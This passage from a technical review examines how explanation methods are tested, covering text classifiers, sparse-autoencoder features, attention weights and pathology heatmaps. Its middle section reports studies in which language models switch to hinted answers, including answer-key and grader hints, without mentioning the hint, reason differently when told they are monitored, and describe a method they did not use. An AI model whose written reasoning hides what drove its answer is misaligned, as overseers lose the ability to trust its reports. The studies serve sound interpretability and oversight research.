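A precision near 0.5 on a two-token shortcut usually means that the method found one token and missed the other. The second measure, mean rank, is how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to find both. For the LSTM on ordered pairs in Toxicity, the length and the average of the gradient had similar precision (0.56 and 0.60), but their mean ranks were 13 and 21.

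These results are now mainly of historical interest. Bastings and colleagues trained only one copy of each model, so small differences in the table mean little. The ranking of methods changed between two architectures, which gives little reason to expect it to carry over to a large generative model. The planted tokens were also perfect predictors, unlike most shortcuts in real text. The procedure is more useful today than the results, because anyone can repeat it on the model and data they care about.

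*Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) tested what explanation methods highlight when the data contain no pattern. The researchers generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random commas and full stops, and labelled them at random. They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on these sequences, ten times each with different random seeds. Both models performed at about chance level, as expected. Since there was no pattern to explain, the top-scoring token should fall equally often at each of the 20 positions.

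With the plain gradient on ModernBERT, attribution fell mostly at the start. On a scale from 0 for an even spread to 1 for the greatest possible departure from it, the gradient scored 0.66 on the comma data and integrated gradients scored 0.16. ModernBERT's position bias was no worse than BERT's on average and much smaller on one dataset, but its preferences for particular tokens were stronger on all three datasets. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that disagreed most with the others about position was also the furthest from an even spread.

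The plain gradient looks poor here, but a close relative of it did best in the planted-token test on BERT. Both results can hold if a gradient finds a strong signal when one exists and otherwise tends to highlight the first token. Alternatively, a network trained on noise may really be more sensitive to its first token, in which case the gradient was right. Either way, a highlight on the first word of a text is worth checking, especially when the classifier's confidence is low.

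### Removing the highlighted words

Most tests of highlights use no planted tokens. They remove words from ordinary text and watch the prediction. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability after removing the highlighted words, and sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else:

comprehensiveness = *f*(whole text) − *f*(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = *f*(whole text) − *f*(highlighted words alone)

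A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of toxicity, and the explanation highlights "idiot":

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| you are a total idiot | 0.90 |
| you are a total | 0.20 |
| idiot | 0.85 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the highlight passes both tests. Now suppose the comment is "you idiot, you moron", and its probability is 0.95 with "idiot" and 0.92 without it. Comprehensiveness is only 0.03. The classifier responds to "idiot" as much as before, but the second insult keeps the probability high. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean that the text is redundant rather than that the explanation is wrong.

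Deleting a word can also leave text that nobody would post, such as "You are a total". In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) looked for classifiers that change their label when the meaning stays the same. Human judges found that only 43.5% of texts edited by plain deletion read fluently, compared with 95.5% when a language model rewrote the passage to weaken the same word. Deleting the most influential word changed one small classifier's label for 17.57% of film-review sentences, but only 1.71% passed automatic checks for unchanged meaning and natural wording. Some of the other label changes were reasonable responses to a changed meaning and others were reactions to broken text, and comprehensiveness combines the two.

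Sun describes two refinements. One weakens the numbers that represent a word instead of deleting the word, and the other averages the effect over different amounts of removed text. Neither helps when the model has learned nothing. In the random-label experiment, both measures were close to zero for all six methods, so they did not reveal that the gradient favoured the first token.

### What highlights leave out

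The ordered-pair shortcut shows a limit that better scoring would not remove. The label depends on whether "#0" or "#1" comes first, but a perfect method highlights both tokens in every text, whatever their order. The reader has to guess the rule by comparing many texts. Bastings and colleagues doubt that anyone could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights, so they tested only shortcuts made of particular words.

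A model's reliance on overlap between two texts is even harder to spot. If a fact-checking model labeled a claim "supported" whenever the claim and the evidence shared enough words, each shared word would receive part of the score, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the model had found the relevant names and places. Scoring pairs can help. Sun compared single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases as explanations. Pairs of phrases did best on most measures, though there was a tension between their comprehensiveness and their agreement with what people had marked as important.

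Style is spread across many words, so highlighting shows it poorly. The house style that Verma's fake-news classifier relied on, for example, consists of many small habits of phrasing and layout, each of which would be highlighted only faintly. A sentence such as "this reads like agency copy" would explain the prediction much better, which is one attraction of having a language model write its own reasons.

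### Testing written reasons with hints

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. The text is easy to read and often improves the answer, but it may not be faithful to how the model reached that answer.

Hint experiments test whether a model's written reasoning mentions an influence that the experimenter has introduced. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added cue that favours a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the experimenter checks whether its written reasoning mentions the cue.

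Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. For one cue, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the arrangement and instead gave reasons why the wrong answer was correct.

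Those models are long obsolete. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to write long chains of reasoning, using six kinds of hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, which produced 10,276 switches to the hinted answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the switches that counted, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model made little difference. The kind of hint made a large one:

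| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data in the question marks this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. The choice of judge does affect the results. Young's main figures come from a language model that read the reasoning and decided whether it depended on the hint. A second procedure, which searched for keywords first, put the overall rate at 82.6% and raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Much of that gap probably comes from reasoning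 that names the professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. A single faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the wording of the hint and the rule for counting.

Someone who sees only the final answer gets a much less complete explanation than someone who can also read the reasoning. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

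There is also a question of what counts as a switch. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, ran three small models hundreds of times on each question, with and without a hint, to measure how the probability of the hinted answer changed. On average a hint added a roughly constant amount Δ to the log-odds of that answer:

log[*p*′/(1 − *p*′)] = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + Δ

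Here *p* is the probability without the hint and *p*′ the probability with it. If *p* is 0.25 and Δ is 1, *p*′ is about 0.48. Rerunning the question without any hint would then produce more than half as many switches to that answer as adding the hint does, and in those cases there would be no hint to acknowledge in the reasoning. Young avoided random variation by using the most repeatable setting. But Young had no control in which the added sentence was irrelevant, so some switches may still have been reactions to a changed prompt rather than the hint.

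The size of Δ had little to do with the quality of the source. A professor's opinion had the largest effect, while a friend's and a dog's had nearly identical effects. For two of the models, the probability of the hinted answer still rose when the prompt described the source as right 0% of the time.

Newer experiments also place the cue outside the question, since models that work as agents pick up information from emails, files and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used the user's political leaning or another preference as the cue. They put it in either the user's message or a software tool's output, and presented it as either a plain summary or raw material such as browsing history. When an answer matched the preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision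 to tailor the answer. All 15 models, which ranged from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, recorded such a decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

Some of those answers may have matched the cue by coincidence. Each scenario came with cues for both sides, so a model with a fixed opinion would match the cue about half the time. The overall match rate in each condition was between 43% and 58%. If models ignored tool outputs more often than messages, coincidence would explain part of the gap. But the cues had the same wording in tool outputs and messages, and the gap appeared in every model.

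### Does silence about a hint make the reasoning false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A few sentences cannot list every influence on a prediction, but those they list may be accurate. To test this, they took reasoning that failed to mention a hint, replaced it with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%. The written steps had therefore contributed to the answer even though they omitted the hint. Further tests suggested that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer partly by changing the steps the model writes.

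Their other argument is weaker. They sampled the reasoning many times and counted how often at least one of *k* samples mentioned the hint. For a hint from a professor, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 samples. They took this as a sign that many of the explanations that omitted the hint were incomplete. But if a single sample mentions the hint with probability *r*, the chance that at least one of *k* does is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ. With *r* = 0.13 and *k* = 16, that is 89%, yet a user who reads one explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time. For hints in hidden data or in visual marks, extra samples made little difference.

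Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still consider any notable amount of it a risk. The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest, since both treat written reasoning as evidence but not as a full account. For example, if the reasoning for a moderation decision mentions the commenter's religion, the moderator has good reason to investigate. Even if it doesn't, the moderator still has to swap the religion and run the model again to see whether the decision changes.

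Readers can sometimes tell from the text alone that a model's explanation is unreliable. In an example from *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to acknowledge hints, a model correctly set out 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625 but gave the product as 0.24609375, the hinted answer, instead of 0.234375. Anyone who checked the multiplication would notice the error without knowing about the hint. Few explanations of a toxicity label or a diagnosis contain a step that is so easy to check.

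Task difficulty probably matters too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, and that models can keep writing long after the answer is settled. A multiple-choice question with the answer supplied needs very little reasoning, so hint tests may show written reasons when they are least faithful. Short classification tasks have much the same problem, since a model can often label a comment without any written steps.

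### Features inside the network

A model's written reasons can omit how it reached an answer, so some researchers examine its computation directly. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues found that one route inside the model looked up roughly how large such a sum should be, while others did the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, carrying digits from one column to the next.

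Finding such routes requires units that a person can interpret. The single numbers inside a language model are poor candidates, because each responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the internal numbers of a finished model, replaces them with a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. If *h* is the list of internal numbers for one token, a common version computes

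*a* = max(0, *Wh* + *c*), then *ĥ* = *Da* + *b*

and adjusts the tables of weights *W* and *D* and the constants *c* and *b* to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *a*ⱼ

The first term makes the reconstruction *ĥ* resemble *h*, and the second makes most entries of *a* zero. Each entry of *a* is called a feature. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, so one that responds to insults becomes the "insult" feature. The name describes when the feature is active, not how it affects the output.

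Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution scores can fill that gap. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one of its middle layers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on sentences from film reviews to predict from the features whether a review is positive. A linear probe was right 76.1% of the time. They then used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction.

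The researchers tested what the features did in GPT-2 by ablating and steering them. Ablation sets a feature to zero and steering adds a fixed amount to it, after which the rest of the network runs as usual. They measured the change in how strongly GPT-2 favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The comparison covered 116 features that the probe used and that were active often enough to study.

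Features with larger SHAP scores tended to have larger effects under steering, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural-network probe. The sign of a score did not reliably predict whether the feature favoured "wonderful" or "awful", with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16 that could easily be chance. The linear probe's raw weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. On the neural-network probe, the correlations between SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Treating that agreement as confirmation would have led an analyst to the wrong conclusion about what drives GPT-2.

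The failure is partly due to the experiment's design, because SHAP explained the probe while the interventions measured GPT-2. SHAP scores are exact for a linear probe, so they must be faithful to it. The experiment shows that the information a probe can extract from a model is a poor guide to the information the model uses, at least for choosing between these two words. This is still useful to know because researchers often use probes to study language models.

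A second test used 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits. When the edit added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, a feature that changed ranked above an unchanged one by SHAP score 79% of the time, where 50% is chance. When the edit deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, this fell to 52%. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The SHAP formula for linear models provides a simpler explanation. A feature's score depends on how far the feature is from its average, and most features have an average near zero because they are usually inactive. A feature that the deletion switches off is therefore close to its average and gets a score near zero.

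### Language models built to be interpretable

A developer can also build named features into a model from the start. Madsen and colleagues did this in Steerling-8B, the model whose training on masked text gives it a natural baseline for missing words. They first needed names for the features, so they built a system that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. Between the main network and the output layer they placed a module that expresses the network's result as a sum of concepts plus a remainder. The score for each possible next word is then

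score = contributions of named concepts + contribution of everything else

This sum is exact, so nobody has to estimate a concept's contribution with a probe or a Shapley value. An operator can also change the output by strengthening or weakening a concept, without retraining the model. The module accounts for 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. In smaller trial models, the penalty for adding concepts did not grow with model size.

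The explanation is exact only for the last step. How a comment activates the concept "religion" in the main network is as hard to interpret as in any other model, and the concept may respond to things its name doesn't suggest. The second term in the sum, the remainder, can also carry an unlabelled shortcut. The design makes it easier to run tests with planted shortcuts, since an experimenter could train the model to use one and check whether it appears under a named concept or in the remainder.

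### The dispute over attention

Long before such models, many researchers thought that text models already contained a readable explanation. Attention is the step in which a network combines information from different tokens. The result for one position is a weighted average

*o* = Σ *α*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

where *v*ᵢ is a list of numbers for token *i* and the weights *α*ᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Colouring each word by its weight produces a highlight at no extra cost, and papers on text classification often printed such pictures as explanations.

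In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention weights as explanations. They found that the weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. For each text separately, they also searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if a classifier gives the same answer whether its attention falls on "terrible" or on "the", the weights cannot be the explanation for that answer.

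Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, and they can't be set freely for each example, so weights found by such a search may not correspond to any model that training would produce. They proposed fairer tests. One replaces the learned weights with equal ones and retrains the classifier. On some datasets this barely reduced accuracy, so attention had little to explain there. Another gives the learned weights to a simpler model that reads each word separately. That model performed better with these weights than with weights from a deliberately misleading model. They concluded that the weights carry information about the task, and that more than one explanation of a prediction can be valid.

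The disagreement is partly over what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace wanted only the model's true reasons to count as an explanation, while Wiegreffe and Pinter would accept one of several plausible accounts. The stricter meaning is the relevant one for finding out what information a model used, and attention meets it poorly. A large weight on a token has little effect if the token's *v*ᵢ is small, and in the later layers *v*ᵢ already mixes in information from other words. Kamp and colleagues cite work showing that large language models put heavy attention on the first tokens of a text regardless of what those tokens mean.

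Direct comparisons support the same conclusion. Chen and Besenk deleted the top-ranked word from each text and found that the label changed more often when the ranking came from occlusion, which scores a word by masking it and rerunning the model, than from attention or integrated gradients. The test favored occlusion because the two measure nearly the same thing. But occlusion needs only one extra run per word, which takes so little compute for a short comment that there is little reason to rely on attention weights.

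## Experiments that test explanations of pathology models

Attention has a narrower role in a pathology model than in a language model. A pathology model usually has one attention step, near the end, and its weights set how much each tile counts towards the description of the slide. Colouring the tissue by these weights gives an attention heatmap. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, note that researchers use heatmaps both to check models and to look for new tissue markers, although hardly anyone has investigated whether the maps are valid.

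### Attention pooling and its heatmap

The encoder turns tile *j* into a list of numbers *z*ⱼ, and a small network gives that list a raw attention value *u*ⱼ. The softmax function converts the raw values into positive weights that add up to 1, and the slide's description *Z* is the weighted average of its tiles:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*u*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*u*ₖ), then *Z* = Σ *a*ⱼ*z*ⱼ

A last layer turns *Z* into a score. If that layer is linear, with weights *w* and no constant, then

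score = *w*·*Z* = Σ *a*ⱼ*e*ⱼ, where *e*ⱼ = *w*·*z*ⱼ

The quantity *e*ⱼ is the tile's evidence, meaning the score the slide would get if it contained only that tile. A heatmap displays *a*ⱼ and leaves out *e*ⱼ. Take a slide with two tiles, where a positive score means tumour:

| Tile | Attention | Evidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | +4 | +1.2 |

The score is 0.5, so the model predicts a tumour. Tile A is the brighter tile on the heatmap, but it lowered the score. Training doesn't prevent this, because it optimises only for a correct slide label.

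In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on bags of handwritten digits, which stand in for slides. In one task, the class depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither, so the experimenters know which digits support an answer and which count against it. A standard attention model classified the bags almost perfectly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its attention scored 0.87 at picking out supporting digits, but 0.53 when it also had to identify digits that counted against the answer. A random ranking scored 0.31. Running each digit through the model alone, which amounts to reading off *e*ⱼ, scored 0.88 on both measures.

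The same team compared attention with pathologists' tumour outlines on the lymph-node slides of CAMELYON16, a public collection. The standard model scored 0.93. TransMIL, a model in which tiles exchange information before pooling, scored 0.28, although it separated tumour slides from healthy ones almost without error. After the exchange, a tile's numbers also contain information about other tiles, so a model that classifies slides accurately can still place high attention outside the tumour.

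Tumour outlines are a loose standard for judging a map. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) counts a tile as tumour if at least 1% of its area overlaps the outline. A map can also match the outlines perfectly while the model relies on something else in the same tiles.

*DTFD-MIL* (2022) found strong false-positive regions in the attention maps of every tumour-free example it examined. This is partly because researchers usually rescale each slide's attention to run from 0 to 1, so the tile with the most attention always appears at full brightness, even if the model weighted all the tiles almost equally. The maps can also depend on when training stops. In *ASMIL*, Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues (2026) followed four attention methods on two datasets and saw the attention swing back and forth between rounds of training instead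 of settling.

### Testing whether a highlighted tile is unusual

Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, developed a significance test for highlighted tiles. For each highlighted tile, they find the three most similar tiles in a reference set of 1,009 healthy tiles and measure the highlighted tile's distance from the most central of the three. An ordinary p-value would be wrong because the attention step and the search already use the same data to choose which tiles to compare. Their p-value instead measures how often a distance this large would arise among data that lead to the same choices.

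At the 5% significance level, 57.0% of the 1,962 highlighted tiles in tumour slides differed from their healthy counterparts, compared with 3.7% of the 297 in healthy slides. The test could not distinguish the other 43.0% of highlighted tiles in tumour slides from healthy tissue, though some of them may be tumour that the test was too weak to detect.

A significant result shows that a tile is unusual, not that it changed the prediction, so a fold in the tissue could also be significant. Hashimoto and colleagues used slides from a single hospital to avoid staining differences. Across hospitals, an unfamiliar stain might well make healthy tiles significant. Their model also squeezes raw attention into the range 0 to 1 before the softmax, so no tile can weigh more than *e* ≈ 2.7 times as much as another, and highlighted tiles stand out less than their colours suggest.

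### Scores that include the direction of the evidence

If the last layer is linear, an analyst can plot *a*ⱼ*e*ⱼ instead of *a*ⱼ. *Additive MIL* proposes building models so that each region's contribution is always exact, but such a model performs less well when the meaning of one tile depends on another. In a second digit task, a bag was positive if it contained two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. Chraki and colleagues' additive model ranked a positive bag above a negative one 81% of the time, compared with 95% for TransMIL.

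Grad-CAM works inside a tile. It takes a layer of an image network that still has a grid layout, in which each map *M*ₖ records where feature *k* appears. It weights each map by *g*ₖ, the average slope of the output with respect to that map, and keeps the positive part:

heatmap = max(0, Σ *g*ₖ*M*ₖ)

The result is coarse, and the final step throws away everything that counted against the prediction.

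Layer-wise relevance propagation keeps the sign. It starts with the output score and passes it backwards, so that each unit's share goes to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For a layer with inputs *x*ᵢ and weights *w*ᵢₖ, the basic rule is

*R*ᵢ = Σ [*x*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ / Σ *x*ₕ*w*ₕₖ] × *R*ₖ, with the outer sum over *k* and the inner sum over *h*

where *R* is relevance. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, extended the method to whole slides, carrying the relevance back through the pooling step to the tiles. If the rule treats the attention weights as fixed, it gives −0.7 and +1.2 in the two-tile example. They wanted scores that distinguish positive from negative evidence, put tiles in the right order and reflect the context of the other tiles. Earlier methods, they argued, either ignored interactions between tiles or could handle only small numbers of them. They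 tested their method on three artificial tasks and four real ones.

Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, adapted integrated gradients, which average the slope along a route from a baseline. For a tumour slide, their baseline is a set of random tiles from tumour-free slides. This avoids both the list of zeros, which need not correspond to any tissue, and the dataset average, which leans towards the commonest class. They also replace the output with its squared distance from the baseline's output:

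*s*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × average slope of ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*)‖² along the route

Here *f* gives the raw scores for all classes. Each tile's value on the map is the average of the absolute values of its *s*ᵢ, which removes the sign again. The map therefore shows which tiles separate the slide from the baseline, but not the direction of each tile's effect.

### Inserting and removing tiles

To compare methods, Vu and colleagues replace a slide's tiles with tiles from another class, then restore the original tiles, starting with the highest-scoring ones. If the ranking is good, the model should need only a few of the original tiles to predict the correct label. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for CLAM, a common attention model. An area of 1 means the predictions are correct from the start. Integrated decision gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, concentrate on the part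 of the route where the output changes most.

| Method | Lymph-node tumour | Papillary kidney cancer | Squamous lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Contrastive integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The contrastive version did best or tied for best in each column, but the task mattered far more than the method. On papillary kidney cancer, ordinary integrated gradients did no better than a random order, probably because the slide starts out full of tiles from other cancer types, and most of them have to be removed before the label changes. With a simpler classifier, the gap on the lymph-node slides almost vanished (0.961 for the plain gradient and 0.965 for the contrastive version). Vu and colleagues did not include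 attention maps in the comparison.

Tile flipping runs the test in reverse. The analyst removes tiles in order of importance and plots the model's confidence, which should fall quickly and steadily. When tile *j* goes, the weights of the remaining tiles grow until they add up to 1 again, so in the linear model

change in score = *a*ⱼ × (score − *e*ⱼ) / (1 − *a*ⱼ)

Removing tile A raises the score from 0.5 to 4, and removing tile B lowers it to −1. A curve that starts by removing the brightest tile would therefore rise first. Chraki and colleagues saw this kind of irregular curve for standard attention on breast cancer slides.

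To fix this, they train a second set of attention weights that must change the prediction while staying close to the first set. Ranking tiles by the difference between the two sets gave a smooth decline. In a related paper, *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning for Digital Pathology* (2026), removing the top tiles also reduced confidence more than in the standard model. But these curves come from differently trained models, so a steeper fall may mean that the new model depends on fewer tiles, rather than that its map is more faithful.

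Removing a tile can understate its importance, as removal did for the comment with two insults. If a large tumour fills a thousand similar tiles, score − *e*ⱼ is close to zero for each of them. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, found that removing the tiles selected by attention barely changed predictions, but keeping only those tiles reduced macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, by 0.078. So the selected tiles were neither necessary nor quite sufficient. Redundant tumour tissue can explain why removing them had little effect, but not why macro-F1 fell when only they were kept.

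The prediction used to test an explanation can determine which method performs better. Some methods first reduce a slide to a pool of candidate tiles and then choose a smaller set from the pool. In *CHARTER*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) used pools of 1,024 tiles and final sets of 32, and tested how well the 32 tiles reproduced the prediction for either the whole slide or the pool. They compared two ways of forming the pool in 15 combinations of task and model. Switching between the whole-slide and pool predictions reversed the winner in four combinations and preserved it in two, and the other nine were too close to call. An explanation of a diagnosis should reproduce the whole-slide prediction, since that is the one the pathologist receives.

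### Models that ignore how the tissue is arranged

Standard attention pooling cannot recognise structures that extend beyond one tile, because it takes a weighted average of the tiles, which is the same whatever order they come in. A heatmap can mislead readers about this because it places every tile at its true position. If the bright tiles follow the edge of a tumour, readers may conclude that the model recognised an invading edge.

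Other models receive the positions but may not use them. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, Li and Su (2026) kept every tile's numbers fixed and shuffled the coordinates. On breast cancer slides, where growth pattern helps to distinguish the subtypes, the accuracy of several strong models hardly changed. They then built bags that all contained the same digits, with a label that depended only on whether five key digits lay close together. TransMIL scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5, and Li and Su's own model scored 0.99. They first train one part of their model on the mix of tiles, then freeze that part and train a second part on neighbouring tiles to correct the remaining errors.

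They suggest that the mix of tissue is easier to learn, and that once a model has used it to reduce its errors, further training does little to make it learn the arrangement. Ignoring the arrangement doesn't always lower accuracy much. On prostate slides, a model with no access to positions scored 0.931 against 0.943 for theirs, perhaps because a single tile already shows much of a gland. But it limits the conclusions a heatmap can support, and shuffling the coordinates is an easy way to check whether a model that receives them uses them.

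Heatmaps do not show how a model combines evidence from different regions. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how closely a model's behaviour matches decision rules that a person can read.

### Why a stain does not show up on a heatmap

A heatmap looks the same whether a tumour tile affects the prediction through the size of its nuclei, the number of immune cells, the colour of the stain or a scanner fault. *SCALE* (2026) adds that the relevant features may extend over the whole slide, in which case showing a location explains little.

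If a laboratory's stain adds the same list of numbers *d* to every tile, the pooling formula shifts *Z* by *d* and the score by *w*·*d*, however the model distributes its attention, because the weights add up to 1. If the stain also raises every *u*ⱼ equally, the softmax cancels the increase and the heatmap does not change.

Suppose the stain adds 2 to the evidence from each tile in the two-tile slide. The evidence becomes +1 and +6, and the score rises from 0.5 to 2.5, while the attention stays at 0.7 and 0.3. The signed contributions change to +0.7 and +1.8, but they divide the stain's effect between the tiles in proportion to attention, so tile A now looks like evidence of a tumour. Real stains don't affect all tissue so evenly, but the same reasoning applies to blur, scanner colour and anything else that covers a whole slide. To detect such an influence, someone has to suspect it and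 test how the score responds when it is changed.

### Concepts and generated tissue

Concept activation vectors begin with a name, such as "necrosis" (dead tissue). The analyst collects tiles that show necrosis and tiles that don't, and trains a linear probe to separate them using the model's internal numbers *h*. The probe supplies a direction *v* that points towards necrosis. The model's sensitivity to the concept is the slope of its output in that direction:

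sensitivity = *v*·∇*f*(*h*)

The analyst then reports the share of cases with positive sensitivity. Innani and colleagues list gland patterns, immune cells and dividing cells among the concepts that suit pathology. Unlike the sentiment probes on GPT-2, this method also measures how the output responds. But it changes internal numbers, not tissue, so nobody can judge by eye whether the edit is realistic. If most of the necrosis examples came from one hospital, *v* would point partly towards that hospital's stain.

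Generative image models produce visible edits. *CPathOGen* (Singhal and Rai, 2026) describes MoPaDi as altering a tile's appearance until a classifier moves towards a chosen prediction. The image generator keeps the result looking like tissue. But several features may change together, such as larger nuclei and a darker stain, and then the images do not show which one changed the prediction.

Singhal and Rai's own system, CPathOGen, starts from an edit to the image instead of the model's prediction. They trained an image generator on 1.4 million tiles from 1,114 breast cancer slides, one per patient. The generator takes a map of where five types of cell should go and 16 numbers that describe the nuclei and the colours. They generate two images from the same random noise, changing one of these inputs and holding the others fixed, and then give both images to the model under test.

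A standard measure of the distance between two sets of images was 36.7 for generated against real tiles and 16.4 for two sets of real tiles, so the generated tiles are not statistically equivalent to real tissue. The edits mostly worked. When a control was raised in steps, the corresponding cell feature, measured by three programs, almost always rose in the same order. Control over the number of cells of each type was weaker, and pathologists have not yet assessed the images.

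The table shows how often each edit changed the predicted breast cancer subtype of a tile. ResNet-50 is a general image network, while CTransPath and UNI2-h are pathology encoders.

| Edit | ResNet-50 | CTransPath | UNI2-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stain brightness | 38.6% | 36.7% | 35.1% |
| Rotation of the image | 28.7% | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Size of nuclei | 36.4% | 31.6% | 36.3% |
| Shape of nuclei | 40.4% | 30.7% | 34.4% |
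| Number of immune cells | 34.7% | 30.4% | 36.2% |
| Separation of immune cells from tumour | 24.8% | 20.0% | 24.3% |

Singhal and Rai summarise each model by dividing its average response to the four biological edits by its average response to stain and rotation. The ratios are 1.07, 1.14 and 1.28, which they read as greater sensitivity to biology. This reading is too generous because rotation has a weak effect, which lowers the denominator. Dividing by the response to stain alone gives about 0.92, 0.79 and 0.92, so brightening or dimming the stain affected all three models more than the average biological edit did. The exact ratios depend on which edit sizes are treated as comparable, but a heatmap would not show a stain effect of this size.

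In a second task, the researchers predicted survival from 16 tiles per patient and edited only one of them. No edit changed more than 1.3% of the predictions. The 15 unedited tiles dilute the effect of an edit, which is realistic for a cluster of immune cells but not for a stain, because a different stain would alter all 16 tiles.

### Moving real tissue

Because a slide model takes a collection of tiles as input, researchers can also edit a slide without generating new images. HIPPO, introduced in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, removes tiles from a slide or transplants tiles into it, then reruns the model. Removing the tumour tests whether it is necessary for a positive result, and adding tumour tiles to a healthy slide tests whether they are sufficient. HIPPO showed that attention models for detecting breast cancer in lymph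 nodes could miss small tumours and that non-tumour tissue could cause wrong predictions. The models' attention maps often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the prediction.

The pooling formula shows how a model can miss a small tumour. Suppose five of a slide's 5,000 tiles are tumour, with evidence +4 each, and the rest are healthy, with evidence −1 each. The slide's score is positive only if the five tumour tiles together receive more than 20% of the attention, so each needs about 250 times the weight of a healthy tile.

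Every tile in such an experiment is real, which is a clear advantage over generated tissue. The slide as a whole may still be unrealistic because a transplanted tumour has no natural border with its new surroundings, but this doesn't affect a model that ignores how tiles are arranged. Transplanted tiles keep the donor's stain, which could affect the model's output, so a careful experiment would also transplant healthy tiles from the same donor to check that they have no effect.

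### Testing a written explanation in a slide viewer

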